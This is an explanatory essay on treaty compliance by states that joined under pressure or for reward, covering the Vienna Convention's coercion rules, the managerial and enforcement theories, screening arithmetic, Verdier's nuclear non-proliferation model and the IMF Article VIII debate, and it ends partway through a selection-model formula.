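# Compliance with International Treaties by States That Joined Under Pressure or for Advantage

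## What it means to join a treaty under pressure

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. States use treaties to limit weapons, open markets, protect prisoners and divide fishing grounds. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, the political scientist Beth Simmons (2010) reports some 3,000 treaties among several states and 27,000 between pairs of states. Most of them, she notes, lack strong outside enforcement, so a government that relies on a treaty has to judge for itself whether the other members will comply. It can base that judgment partly on why they joined.

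Suppose two states ratify the same treaty banning a class of weapon. The first owns none of these weapons, and its parliament has wanted the ban for years. The second has a stockpile and generals who want to keep it, and it ratifies because its largest trading partners have threatened sanctions against any state that stays out. The second state has a stronger motive to cheat, but the trading partners that threatened sanctions may keep watching it closely, while nobody watches the first. It is therefore unclear which state the other members should trust more. Proposals for international limits on advanced AI raise the same question, because they would need some reluctant states to join.

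### How a state joins and leaves

Most of the rules on joining a treaty are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1969. The official British edition, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), contains the text and the declarations that governments attached when they joined.

A state usually signs a treaty first, but where the treaty requires ratification, signature alone does not bind the state to its terms. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, signature shows that the state is willing to continue the process and obliges it in the meantime to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, that duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not become a party. A signatory accepts the treaty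 as binding by ratifying it. The time between signing and ratifying allows the government to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that joins a treaty others have already negotiated and signed does so by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

A state may also join with a reservation, a statement made on signing or joining that excludes or modifies certain provisions as they apply to that state. The Vienna Convention allows this unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A reluctant government can use a reservation to join under pressure while accepting fewer or weaker obligations.

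A state may withdraw from a treaty under the treaty's own exit clause or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. In either case, the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice. A state that joins under threat and lawfully withdraws once the threat has gone does not violate the treaty by leaving, and its departure will not appear in a count of violations among current members.

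### Compliance and treaty effect

Compliance is conduct that matches what a treaty requires, whatever the reason. Kreps and Arend (2006), in *Why States Follow the Rules*, start from a similar definition and show that it fits real cases awkwardly. In 1982 the United States refused to sign the Convention on the Law of the Sea, mainly because President Reagan objected to its rules on mining the deep seabed. In 1983 he announced that the country would still follow the provisions on traditional uses of the ocean, such as navigation and overflight, towards states that did the same. American policy therefore matched most of a treaty the United States had not joined. Kreps and Arend conclude that participation is a matter of degree. The case also shows that a state's conduct can match a treaty without membership being the cause.

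Compliance must therefore be distinguished from the treaty effect, which is the difference between what a member does and what the same state would have done outside the treaty. Suppose a treaty has 100 members, of which 90 comply. If those 90 would have behaved the same way outside the treaty because the rule suited them, and the other ten would have broken it either way, compliance is 90% and the treaty effect is zero.

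Another 50 states never joined, and 20 of them follow the rule anyway. A researcher who compares the two groups finds compliance rates of 90% and 40% and may credit the treaty with a gain of 50 percentage points, although the whole gap existed before anyone joined. The gap is a selection effect that arises through screening, because the states that chose to join were already more likely to comply.

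A second invented treaty has 100 members that joined under pressure. Of these, 60 comply, but only 20 would have followed the rule outside the treaty. Its compliance record is much worse than the first treaty's, but its effect is 40 points larger. A treaty cannot improve the compliance of a state that already follows its rule, so the largest effects are possible among reluctant members, which are also the most likely to cheat. The second treaty's effect would be smaller if outsiders would have punished the forbidden conduct with or without a treaty, because more than 20 of these states would then have followed the rule outside it.

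A treaty's effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same state inside and outside the treaty at the same time. Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, concedes that her own account makes the difficulty worse, because if governments mostly ratify treaties they are willing to carry out, members will tend to be good compliers already. Comparing members with non-members can therefore overstate a treaty's effect. It can also understate the effect, because states that never ratify may still take up the treaty's norms, as Simmons points out in her later review. Selection models and matching are statistical methods that try to correct these errors, but researchers who study the International Monetary Fund disagree about how well they work.

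### Why states join

The simplest reason to join a treaty is agreement with its aims. Simmons thinks this is the usual reason for joining human rights treaties, and that in most cases governments ratify those they believe in and can carry out without undue difficulty. Other governments join for a reward, such as aid, trade, technology, a place in an organisation or diplomatic credit. A rewarded accession is one in which the reward is the state's main reason for joining.

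An ally or patron can pressure a state to join a treaty by indicating that its supply of weapons, troops or credit depends on joining. An adversary can do so by threatening sanctions or force. A state that joins mainly to avoid a penalty for staying out has made a pressured accession, whether it deposits an instrument of ratification or of accession.

Some governments join to gain an advantage over a rival. A state may accept a limit on its own arms because the same limit constrains its rival more. States can also compete through reputation. During the Cold War, Simmons writes, American and Soviet leaders championed different kinds of rights to claim the moral high ground in their competition for allies. Other governments ratify because their neighbours have. Sociologists attribute this to the spread of an idea about how a modern state should behave. But Simmons finds that imitation is likely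 to be strongest in regions where rights practices have converged little and information is thin, which suggests to her that governments follow their peers for strategic reasons.

Whether an offer counts as a reward or a threat depends on the starting point. *The America First Trade Policy in Practice* (2025) describes how governments around the world negotiated with the United States in 2025 for agreements that would shield them from the worst of its new tariffs. A lower rate is a reward compared with the new tariff, but only partial relief from a threat compared with the year before. Later compliance probably depends less on the label than on whether the United States still has leverage, meaning the power to penalize a state or withhold benefits after it has joined, in this case by putting the tariff back.

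Simmons sorts these motives into three groups. Sincere ratifiers value the content of a treaty and expect to comply with it. "False negatives" are governments that agree with a treaty in principle but stay out because ratification is politically or institutionally difficult at home. Her usual example is the United States, which for decades did not ratify the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, although the covenant closely resembles its own Bill of Rights.

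Strategic ratifiers do not value a treaty's obligations and join for benefits unrelated to its content. They get an immediate, assured benefit, such as praise or an end to criticism, and accept the risk that someone may later hold them to the treaty. Joining makes sense only while others are unlikely to notice the insincerity, since exposure destroys the benefit. Some governments expect to be out of power before the treaty is enforced, while others misjudge the odds of enforcement. Simmons expected such ratifications to become rarer as scrutiny of governments increased.

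She designed the scheme for human rights, where in her account the pressure to comply comes mainly from a government's own citizens and courts. The scheme fits the state with the weapons stockpile less well. That state is not a sincere ratifier, because it does not value the ban. But it may fully intend to comply if its trading partners make their threat depend on whether it destroys the weapons and can check that it does. If they only require a signature, it has little reason to comply. The state joins under pressure in both cases, but its likelihood of complying differs because the outsiders demand different things.

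### Coercion in the law of treaties

Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty in force binds its parties and "must be performed by them in good faith". Article 27 bars a party from using its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform the treaty. Neither article contains an exception for states that joined unwillingly. Articles 51 and 52 contain the narrow exceptions for coercion.

Under Article 51, a state's consent to a treaty has no legal effect if someone obtained it by coercing the state's representative "through acts or threats directed against him". The International Law Commission drafted the rule, and its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) explains that it covers threats to injure a negotiator's family or to ruin his career by exposing a private indiscretion. It cites the 1939 treaty that created a German protectorate over Bohemia and Moravia. President Hácha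 of Czechoslovakia and his foreign minister signed that treaty under something like third-degree interrogation and the gravest threats against their country.

Article 52 covers coercion of the state itself. A treaty is void if it was brought about by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of international law in the United Nations Charter. The Commission noted that before the League of Nations, lawyers held that force did not affect a treaty's validity. Article 52 reversed that doctrine, but it does not apply to treaties concluded while the older rule held.

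Coercion has unusually strict consequences. A victim of fraud or bribery can lose its right to challenge a treaty if it keeps treating the treaty as valid, but under Article 45 a coerced state does not lose that right. The parties also cannot keep the harmless clauses of a coerced treaty, because Article 44 forbids separating its provisions. The Commission wanted such treaties to be void from the start so that a state, once free of the threat, could decide about the arrangement as a legal equal. If it chose to keep the terms, it would in effect be making a new treaty. By the same reasoning, if one state is forced into a multilateral treaty, its own consent is null.

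Some members of the Commission wanted the article to mention economic pressure, such as threats "to strangle the economy of a country", but the Commission confined the rule to force in violation of the Charter and left its exact scope to later practice. The diplomats at Vienna then dealt with other kinds of pressure in a separate declaration, annexed to the conference's Final Act (United Nations, 1969). The declaration condemns the use of pressure "in any form, whether military, political, or economic" to coerce a state into a treaty in violation of sovereign equality and free consent. It does not make the resulting treaty void, and Just Security, a law and policy site, describes it as non-binding.

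When Syria acceded to the Convention in 1970, it declared that it read "force" in Article 52 to include economic, political, military and psychological coercion. The United Kingdom rejected this as a misreading of what the conference had decided, while Sweden answered more cautiously that practice under the Charter should settle the meaning. The narrow reading, limited to armed force, has largely prevailed, but the tariff agreements have revived the complaint behind Syria's declaration. Opinio Juris' *Unequal Treaties Revisited* (2026) discusses the old charge that bargains between very unequal states undermine the duty to perform treaties. Some cases involving armed force are also unclear. Opinio Juris' *Bombs for Bargains* (2026), on a possible agreement between Iran and the United States, calls the practical application of Article 52 uncertain because real negotiations so often take place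 amid conflict and inequality.

It is fairly clear that a state that ratified to avoid sanctions has the same legal obligations as one that ratified from conviction, unless its case falls within these narrow grounds. Whether it will comply is a separate question, and a version of it arose during the drafting of Article 52. Some jurists objected that the article would be useless because the threat that made a state accept a treaty would also make it carry the treaty out, valid or not. The Commission answered that the United Nations now provided a framework in which the rule could work. The objection has force as a prediction of how states will behave, but only while the threat lasts.

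### Why motives are hard to measure

Researchers need to know why states joined a treaty to test whether their motives predict compliance. Kreps and Arend admit that outsiders can never know with certainty why a state signed or ratified, but argue that an imperfect judgement is better than none. They examined the reasons that nineteen global and regional powers gave for their positions on four treaties, including the Kyoto Protocol on climate and the treaty against land mines.

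A government's stated reasons for joining a treaty are weak evidence of its motives in the cases that matter here. A strategic ratifier benefits only while others believe it is sincere, so it will give the reasons a sincere one would give. Conversely, a government that wants a treaty may tell opponents at home that foreigners left it no choice. And a single government can have several motives at once. In the state with the stockpile, the finance ministry may fear sanctions, the foreign ministry may want better relations with its neighbours, and a few officials may think the weapons are useless anyway. Calling this a pressured accession means judging that the sanctions mattered most, and two careful historians could disagree about that.

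A treaty binds the state even after a change of government, and the new government may view it differently from the one that joined. A president who ratified out of conviction may lose office to one who despises the treaty, or a dictator who ratified under pressure may be replaced by democrats who would have joined freely. The motive for joining is therefore, at best, a guide to the first years of membership.

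Inferring a state's motive for joining a treaty from its later conduct makes the argument circular. If a researcher classes a state as a strategic ratifier because it broke the treaty, the finding that strategic ratifiers break treaties follows from the classification alone. A fair test needs evidence of motive that predates the conduct being predicted, such as a recorded threat, a promised loan, or a forecast of which states would have joined without either.

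## What theories of compliance predict

A fair test of motives also requires predictions made in advance, and theories of compliance differ on what a reluctant member will do. Much of the disagreement goes back to a 1990s exchange. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes thought most treaty violations were unintended. The political scientist George Downs and his co-authors replied that most treaties required too little of states to tempt them to cheat.

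### Why states might comply without enforcement

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their treaties, though they doubt that anyone could prove it. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Chayes and Chayes consider the rival assumption, that states keep treaties only when doing so benefits them, equally unprovable.

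Some theorists expect states to comply for reasons of efficiency, interest and obligation. Officials have little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, so a government usually follows the rule it already has. States also negotiate treaties for years and need not sign one that does not suit them, so the final text tends to reflect their interests. And officials generally believe that treaties bind. For example, if no treaty had limited missile defences, the United States would have made only a limited response to a Soviet defence system, but the same system built in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have damaged all areas of the two countries' relations.

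Chayes and Chayes attribute most violations to unclear rules, weak capacity or the time that large changes take. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the periphery of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border. Whether these complied was arguable, but it eventually admitted that a later one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the border, was a breach. Weak capacity hindered compliance with the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Four years after its signing, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption, and most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Chayes and Chayes add that a treaty can survive considerable noncompliance, much as a speed limit does when most drivers exceed it slightly.

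The argument from interests applies poorly to states that joined under pressure. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that some governments joined human rights treaties to appease an audience at home or abroad and had little intention of carrying them out. They also write that if violations are widespread, the original bargain probably did not reflect the interests of the states bound by it. Their theory therefore implies worse compliance by a state that had to accept finished terms than by one that negotiated under equal pressure but won concessions. Habit and a sense of obligation could still encourage both to comply.

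Later work suggests that treaty ambiguity may be strategic. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Kassab and Zaki (2020) model vagueness as something negotiators choose so that governments with weaker institutions can join without clearly breaking the terms. They scored five ozone and climate treaties for precision and compared the scores with ratifications and emissions from 1980 to 2018. States were less likely to ratify the vaguer treaties, and ratifying a vague treaty was associated with higher carbon dioxide emissions. The evidence is thin because it covers only five treaties, two of which regulate ozone-depleting chemicals, not carbon dioxide. Still, a government under pressure has reason to prefer a vague text, because it can satisfy the states pressing it by joining and later dispute what it promised.

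### Why high compliance may mean little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties and seldom enforce them, but reject the conclusion that enforcement is therefore unimportant. They attribute that conclusion to a "managerial school" that includes Chayes and Chayes.

They compare the school's reasoning to that of a board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her school district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that has kept its music budget, counts equally few mistakes in both, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. States similarly choose what to agree to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to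 break.

Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if complying with it means a large change from the policies its members would otherwise have followed, and shallow if it means little change. To show why depth matters, they model two states that each start with a tariff of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. The only deterrent is the threat that the other state will restore its tariff for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment lasting two periods. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, and even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about payoffs and interest rates, but the general result is that deeper treaties need heavier punishments. The violator must lose at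 least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, though the punishment does not have to match the harm to anyone else.

Downs and colleagues find few historical examples of deep agreements without enforcement. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty, for instance, allowed the superpowers to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its members broke it repeatedly. Japan did so systematically and often in secret, and two American aircraft carriers displaced close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. Unclear wording or lack of capacity cannot explain ships that far over the limit.

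Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged many times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had them, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, at a cost to its operator of about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school credits the easier inspection, and Downs and colleagues credit the detentions. Because the new rule introduced both at once, the case cannot show which explanation is right.

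The enforcement theory also has exceptions. The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic arsenals at the end of the Cold War were deep but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system, which would otherwise have built the weapons, was disappearing, so the treaties may have required less than they seemed to. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because it is usually possible to argue that a successful treaty was shallow. Treaties can also be enforced without a formal clause. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that the expectation of punishment for a dramatic breach helped sustain some American-Soviet arms agreements.

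The same treaty can require more change from some members than from others, as a weapons ban does when only some of them have stockpiles. A state that has to be pushed into a treaty would usually have to give something up to comply, so the enforcement theory predicts that pressured members will need more policing than the treaty's average compliance record suggests.

### The incentive condition

The enforcement theory can be reduced to one inequality. Let B be the benefits of membership, such as aid or access to technology, that a state would lose if caught cheating. Let G be the gain from cheating, p the probability of detection and F the penalty that follows.

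A state that complies receives B. A state that cheats receives G, keeps B with probability 1 − p, and pays F with probability p. Its average payoff is G + (1 − p)B − pF. Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

B ≥ G + (1 − p)B − pF,

which simplifies to

G ≤ p(F + B).

A state complies when the gain from cheating is no larger than the expected cost, which is the probability of detection times the sum of the penalty and the lost benefits. If, for example, the gain is 10, the probability of detection 0.5, the penalty 30 and the benefits zero, the expected cost is 15 and the state complies. If the penalty falls to 15, the expected cost falls to 7.5 and the state cheats, even though its opinion of the treaty has not changed. Better inspection could restore compliance, since a detection probability of 0.8 would raise the expected cost to 12. An aid programme worth 10 that donors would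 cancel on discovering a violation could also restore it, since the expected cost would rise to 12.5 with the detection probability still at 0.5.

The motive for joining affects this calculation only indirectly. A sincere ratifier has little to gain from cheating, so it complies even when penalties are small, while a reluctant state has more to gain and needs a larger deterrent. Rewards and threats used to secure ratification affect later compliance only if they leave outsiders with leverage. A loan paid out in full on the day of ratification gives the state no reason to comply afterwards, and a penalty for staying out deters cheating only if outsiders would also impose it for cheating.

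Chayes and Chayes, in a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, argue that the likelihood of being caught deters violations even without sanctions, because it reduces the benefit a cheat can expect. This holds when detection prevents the gain, as when inspectors find a secret weapons plant before it has produced anything. The condition for compliance then becomes (1 − p)G ≤ p(F + B). With the numbers above and a penalty of 15, the left side is 5 and the right side is 7.5, so the state that defected earlier now complies. But a state that faces no penalty and has no benefits to lose will still cheat unless detection is certain or cheating is itself expensive.

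The condition treats a state as a single calculating actor that can comply if it wants to, an assumption Chayes and Chayes dispute. The values of p and F are also only the government's expectations, which can be wrong. Outsiders may announce a penalty and then fail to impose it. In the naval case, according to a historian whom Downs and colleagues cite, American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept them from responding effectively to those they knew of.

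### How pressure weakens screening

Other members usually cannot observe how much a state would gain by cheating, so they have to infer it, partly from its decision to join. In her review of the field, Simmons distinguishes two kinds of burden that make a commitment believable. Burdens that a state accepts before or on joining can screen out governments that intend to cheat, because those governments would not find joining worthwhile. Burdens that follow a violation can constrain a government by changing what it wants to do once it is a member. If a treaty only screens, membership predicts compliance but does not explain it. Scholars have long disputed whether the record of the International Monetary Fund's members shows screening or constraining.

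Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what pressure does to screening. In an illustrative world of 200 states, 100 are sincere and 100 are not. Without pressure, 90% of the sincere states join a treaty and 20% of the others do. The treaty then has 90 sincere members and 20 insincere ones, so the probability that a given member is sincere is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

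Suppose a group of powerful states now threatens sanctions, and 80% of the insincere states join instead of 20%. The treaty still has 90 sincere members, but it also has 80 insincere ones. The probability that a given member is sincere falls to 90/170, or 0.53, barely above the 0.50 an observer would have assumed before anyone joined.

Membership has become a poor guide to intentions, with 47% of members insincere, but the share that violates the treaty may be different. Insincere states comply if the incentive condition holds for them, and sincere ones can fail for lack of money or expertise. If all the sincere members and half the others comply, the compliance rate is 91% without pressure (100 of 110 members) and 76% with it (130 of 170). Pressure therefore lowers the rate by 15 points but adds 30 compliant members. Which figure matters depends on the treaty. For a fishing agreement, 30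 more compliant states may be well worth some cheating, whereas a single violator could defeat a ban on a very dangerous weapon.

Less information is also lost if the pressure is public and selective. If everyone knows which states were threatened, members can still treat joining freely as a sign of sincerity and watch the threatened states more closely. Secret pressure is worse because it casts doubt on every member's sincerity.

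### Verdier's model of the nuclear regime

The most detailed model of pressure and reward in treaty-making concerns the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008) treats the nuclear powers as a single buyer and the other states as sellers of a promise not to build the bomb. The price depends on each state's compliance cost, which is high if it has a dangerous neighbour and low if not.

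The nuclear powers could offer every state the same terms in one treaty. This is cheap to negotiate, but to attract the most reluctant state they would have to offer its price to everyone. They could instead bargain with each state separately and pay no more than necessary, but then they would have to negotiate over a hundred deals. The best solution in the model combines the two methods and adds a third:

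- States with low compliance costs join on the terms of the treaty alone, which offered access to civilian nuclear technology. Mexico, Peru and Senegal were among those that ratified quickly.
- States with intermediate costs need something more, such as a superpower's promise to defend them or a threat to withdraw support. Verdier places most European allies of the superpowers here, along with South Korea and Taiwan.
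- States with high costs are too expensive to win over, so the nuclear powers leave them out and punish them. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed.

Verdier's equations contain the incentive condition. D is the penalty for staying out, G is now the value of having the bomb minus the cost of building it, and the other letters mean the same as before. A state prefers joining and complying to staying out if G ≤ B + D. It prefers complying to cheating if G ≤ p(F + B). Because D appears only in the first condition, a threat against outsiders makes states more willing to join without making them more willing to comply.

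Verdier draws what he calls a less intuitive conclusion from this. If the nuclear powers raise the penalty for staying out, they must also raise the penalty for cheating, because the harsher threat brings in states that give up more by complying. In an illustrative case, the benefits of membership are 6, the penalty for staying out is 4 and the probability of detecting cheating is 0.5. States that give up as much as 10 by complying will join, and a penalty of 14 is enough to deter them from cheating. If the penalty for staying out rises to 8, states that give up as much as 14 will join, and the penalty for cheating must rise to 22. The penalty for cheating has to rise by twice as much as the penalty for staying out because half of all cheating goes undetected.

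The equations also imply that a state that joined for a continuing reward should be somewhat easier to keep compliant than one that joined from fear, if everything else is equal. If the nuclear powers cut the benefits from 6 to 2 and raise the penalty for staying out from 4 to 8, a state with a gain of 10 will still join. But it then has less to lose, so deterring it from cheating takes a penalty of 18 instead of 14.

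In the model's solution, all members comply, including those that joined under threat, because the nuclear powers set the penalties high enough. This assumes, generously, that everyone knows how burdensome compliance is for each state, so the screening problem does not arise, and that everyone believes the promises and threats. Relaxing either assumption would allow some states to join and then cheat.

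Verdier's history of the years from 1977 to 1991 suggests that some members cheat when enforcement weakens. The countries that exported nuclear technology disagreed over what to sell, and their joint group stopped meeting for thirteen years. Inspections stayed weak, and in that period four members of the treaty, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, began to cheat. Poor monitoring is not the only possible cause, since Verdier attributes the faster Iranian, Iraqi and North Korean programmes partly to declining confidence in Soviet protection. Either explanation fits the incentive condition, because losing a protector also reduces the benefits a member has at stake.

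Verdier used data on 157 countries to test what affected how quickly states ratified. He estimates that a state with an enduring rival ratified at a rate 41% lower than a similar state without one, and that a superpower's guarantee of defence raised the rate by 71%. The members of the Rio Pact, an alliance between the United States and Latin American countries, were slower to ratify despite their guarantee, and Verdier has no ready explanation. The rate was also about half as high in 1977–91 as in other years, although other features of that period could have contributed. The results support his account of which states needed persuading, but they do not show whether the states that superpowers persuaded went on to comply.

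### How an insincere commitment can come to bind

According to incentive-based theories, a reluctant state complies only while outsiders can detect and penalize cheating. Other theories describe how a commitment may gain force within the state, so that compliance could continue after foreign leverage ends.

Courts are the most direct mechanism. Chayes and Chayes note that a treaty becomes part of domestic law in the United States and many other countries. A judge can then hold the government to a promise that it made only to please foreigners. International courts can also help. Simmons reports a study by Sara Mitchell and Paul Hensel in which governments were more likely to comply with a ruling by an authoritative third party than with an agreement they had reached on their own. Her explanation is that obeying a court looks lawful, whereas conceding to an adversary looks weak. This difference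 should matter especially to a government whose opponents already accuse it of giving in to threats. But neither kind of court can do much where the government controls its own judges and rejects the jurisdiction of international courts.

Domestic groups can use a treaty against the government that signed it. In Dai's theory, as Simmons summarizes it, the bodies that monitor treaties publish information that voters would otherwise lack, and voters punish a government whose violations they dislike. The theory depends on many voters wanting compliance. Duck of Minerva's *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013), a post on a political science blog, adds that the supporters of compliance must be able to win with an international institution's help but not without it. Pressure to join could make this domestic enforcement less effective if the public resents it, since the treaty's defenders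 would appear to side with the foreigners who imposed it.

Bureaucracies tend to follow rules. An official who proposes an open violation has to persuade colleagues who normally comply. When the Reagan administration wanted to develop a space-based missile defence, the Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each planned test against the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, according to Chayes and Chayes, but the rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. A determined leader can also bypass the officials who handle the treaty. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme while Iraq remained a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By Verdier's account, the programme employed 7,000 people and stayed hidden from inspectors for nearly a decade.

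A government may also comply to protect its reputation, even if it never valued the treaty. Simmons cites research by Douglas Gibler showing that governments that broke their alliances were much less likely to form new ones. The effect of reputation is limited, however, because a state can be known as reliable in trade but unreliable on human rights, and other governments cannot judge conduct they do not see. Reputation probably matters even less when everyone knows that a state joined under threat, because breaking the promise then reveals less about how the state treats promises it made freely, and keeping it earns less trust.

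Finally, officials may come to believe in a rule that they first accepted for other reasons. In an earlier review, Simmons observes that scholars who attribute compliance to converging norms do not rule out coercion as a cause of the convergence. The change can be shallow, as when a government copies its peers to avoid embarrassment, or it can alter what officials want. The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel expects persuasion to work best on people without firm prior views, which suggests it would work less well on generals who already want a prohibited weapon.

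Some evidence suggests that legal commitment can outweigh outside pressure. Between 2002 and 2006 the United States pressed other countries to promise never to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, in some cases by threatening to withdraw military aid. The promise conflicted with the obligations of the court's members. Judith Kelley, whose study Simmons describes, found that members strongly committed to the rule of law tended to refuse. Costa Rica, Estonia and Australia refused, while Botswana agreed. But many of the court's members had joined because they supported it. The study therefore shows that law can keep a willing member compliant despite pressure to defect, but not whether it can do the same for a member that joined under pressure.

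### Predictions that evidence can test

All these theories are consistent with a reluctant state complying while powerful outsiders watch it closely. Their predictions differ more when the treaty becomes more burdensome, inspection weakens, or the outsiders lose interest. The most informative cases are therefore those where one of these conditions changes and the others stay roughly the same.

| Theory | Prediction for a state that joined under pressure | Finding that would count against it |
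|---|---|---|
| Managerial theory | It complies about as well as other states with equal capacity and equally clear obligations, if the terms took account of its interests. | Capable states often and deliberately break clear rules that they helped to negotiate. |
| Enforcement theory | Its compliance falls as the treaty demands more of it, unless penalties rise as well. | Reluctant states carry out costly obligations with no penalty or reward in prospect. |
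| Incentive condition | It complies while detection, penalties and benefits at risk outweigh the gain from cheating. The threat that made it join matters only if it also applies to cheating. | Compliance stays the same after detection or penalties collapse, although the gain from cheating remains large. |
| Screening | It complies less than a state that joined freely and faces the same penalties. | Pressured and willing members comply equally well when penalties are weak. |
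| Verdier's model | It complies while the treaty's sponsors maintain inspections, side payments and penalties. Harsher threats against outsiders require harsher penalties for members. | Sponsors bring in states with dangerous rivals by threat alone, leave penalties for cheating unchanged, and see no more violations. |
| Domestic and reputational routes | Its compliance outlasts the pressure if it has independent courts, organised supporters of the treaty, rule-bound officials or a reputation to protect. | Compliance ends with the pressure as often in states with these features as in states without them. |

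## The IMF debate on who joins and who complies

Political scientists have debated whether accepting one article of the treaty that founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, changes what governments do (constraining) or only attracts governments that would have complied anyway (screening). States pushed into accepting the article might improve as well if it constrains, but there is much less reason to expect that if it only screens.

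### What Article VIII requires

Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement forbids governments to restrict payments for current international transactions. These are routine cross-border payments, such as those for imports, shipping, insurance and loan interest, and the money that migrants send home. If a company owes a foreign supplier, the authorities must let it obtain the currency to pay. Governments may still control movements of capital. A government may want to restrict current payments because it is running out of foreign currency or because it wants to favour exports over imports.

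A state can belong to the Fund without accepting this obligation. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, explains that many founding members could not lift their restrictions on payments at once. Article XIV therefore lets a new member keep its restrictions and sets no deadline for removing them. When the government is ready, it informs the Fund that it accepts Article VIII. Researchers call this step signing, although the state is already a party to the treaty. A government cannot formally withdraw its acceptance.

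The Fund has considerable influence over who accepts and when. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reports that the Fund uses annual consultations to encourage governments to reduce their restrictions, and usually urges them to accept only after they have done so. Under official policy, members should also satisfy themselves before accepting that they are unlikely to need restrictions in the foreseeable future. The Fund does not directly reward members for accepting or punish them for declining. It can bar violators from its resources, but it has seldom used its formal remedies.

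### The first estimate

Simmons argued that governments accept Article VIII to convince investors and traders that payments will stay unrestricted. Acceptance makes a reversal more costly because it ties the government to a clear standard, opens its policy to regular review and gives outsiders grounds to complain. In this account, the Fund does little of the enforcing, and businesses do it by taking their trade and investment elsewhere. Her results partly fitted this argument. Governments were more likely to accept and comply when others in their region did, and those with a reputation for the rule of law at home complied more.

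Her data contain 3,100 yearly observations of up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted the article restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 observations, or 26%. The others did so in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76%. This gap of 50 percentage points is not adjusted for any other differences between the two groups.

Simmons used regression to account for some of those differences. Regression estimates how acceptance relates to restrictions among states that are similar in other measured respects, such as economic growth, currency reserves and use of IMF credit. She estimated that acceptance made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with the largest difference in the second year after a state's last restriction.

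Regression can adjust only for measured variables. A government's belief in open markets or its wish for good standing at the Fund could lead it both to accept Article VIII and to leave payments unrestricted. Von Stein suspected that Simmons's estimate of the treaty's effect included the effects of such unmeasured motives.

### What changed before acceptance

Her first evidence was the timing. The share of future members that restricted payments began to fall sharply about four years before acceptance, from 70% to 31%. It fell a little further just after acceptance and rose somewhat about two years later. With measured factors held constant, states within four years of accepting behaved no differently from states that had already accepted. States that eventually accepted had restricted payments less than states that never accepted, even decades beforehand.

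A legal promise cannot bind a government that has not yet made it, so the early improvement looks like screening. Governments might also have improved in advance to build a reputation they would need later, but von Stein doubted this. She reasoned that if the promise itself improved compliance, the Fund would press for the promise first and the reforms afterwards, but it presses for the reforms first. Governments protecting a reputation also should not have slipped after making the promise.

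In their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) treat early improvement as part of the treaty's effect. A government that expects consequences for breaking a promise has good reason to check that it can keep the promise before making it. On that view, Simmons's original estimate was too low because it left out changes that governments made in preparation.

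The timing fits both accounts. To choose between them, a researcher would have to know whether the same governments would have lifted their payment restrictions if Article VIII had not existed.

### A model of hidden motives

To estimate the influence of motives that nobody had measured, von Stein adapted a selection model, a method that the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s. The model treats accepting the article and restricting payments as two related decisions. It divides each into a part that measured factors explain and a remainder that they do not. For a state that has accepted, the tendency to restrict payments is

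y* = α + xβ + ε, with corr(ε, μ) = ρ.

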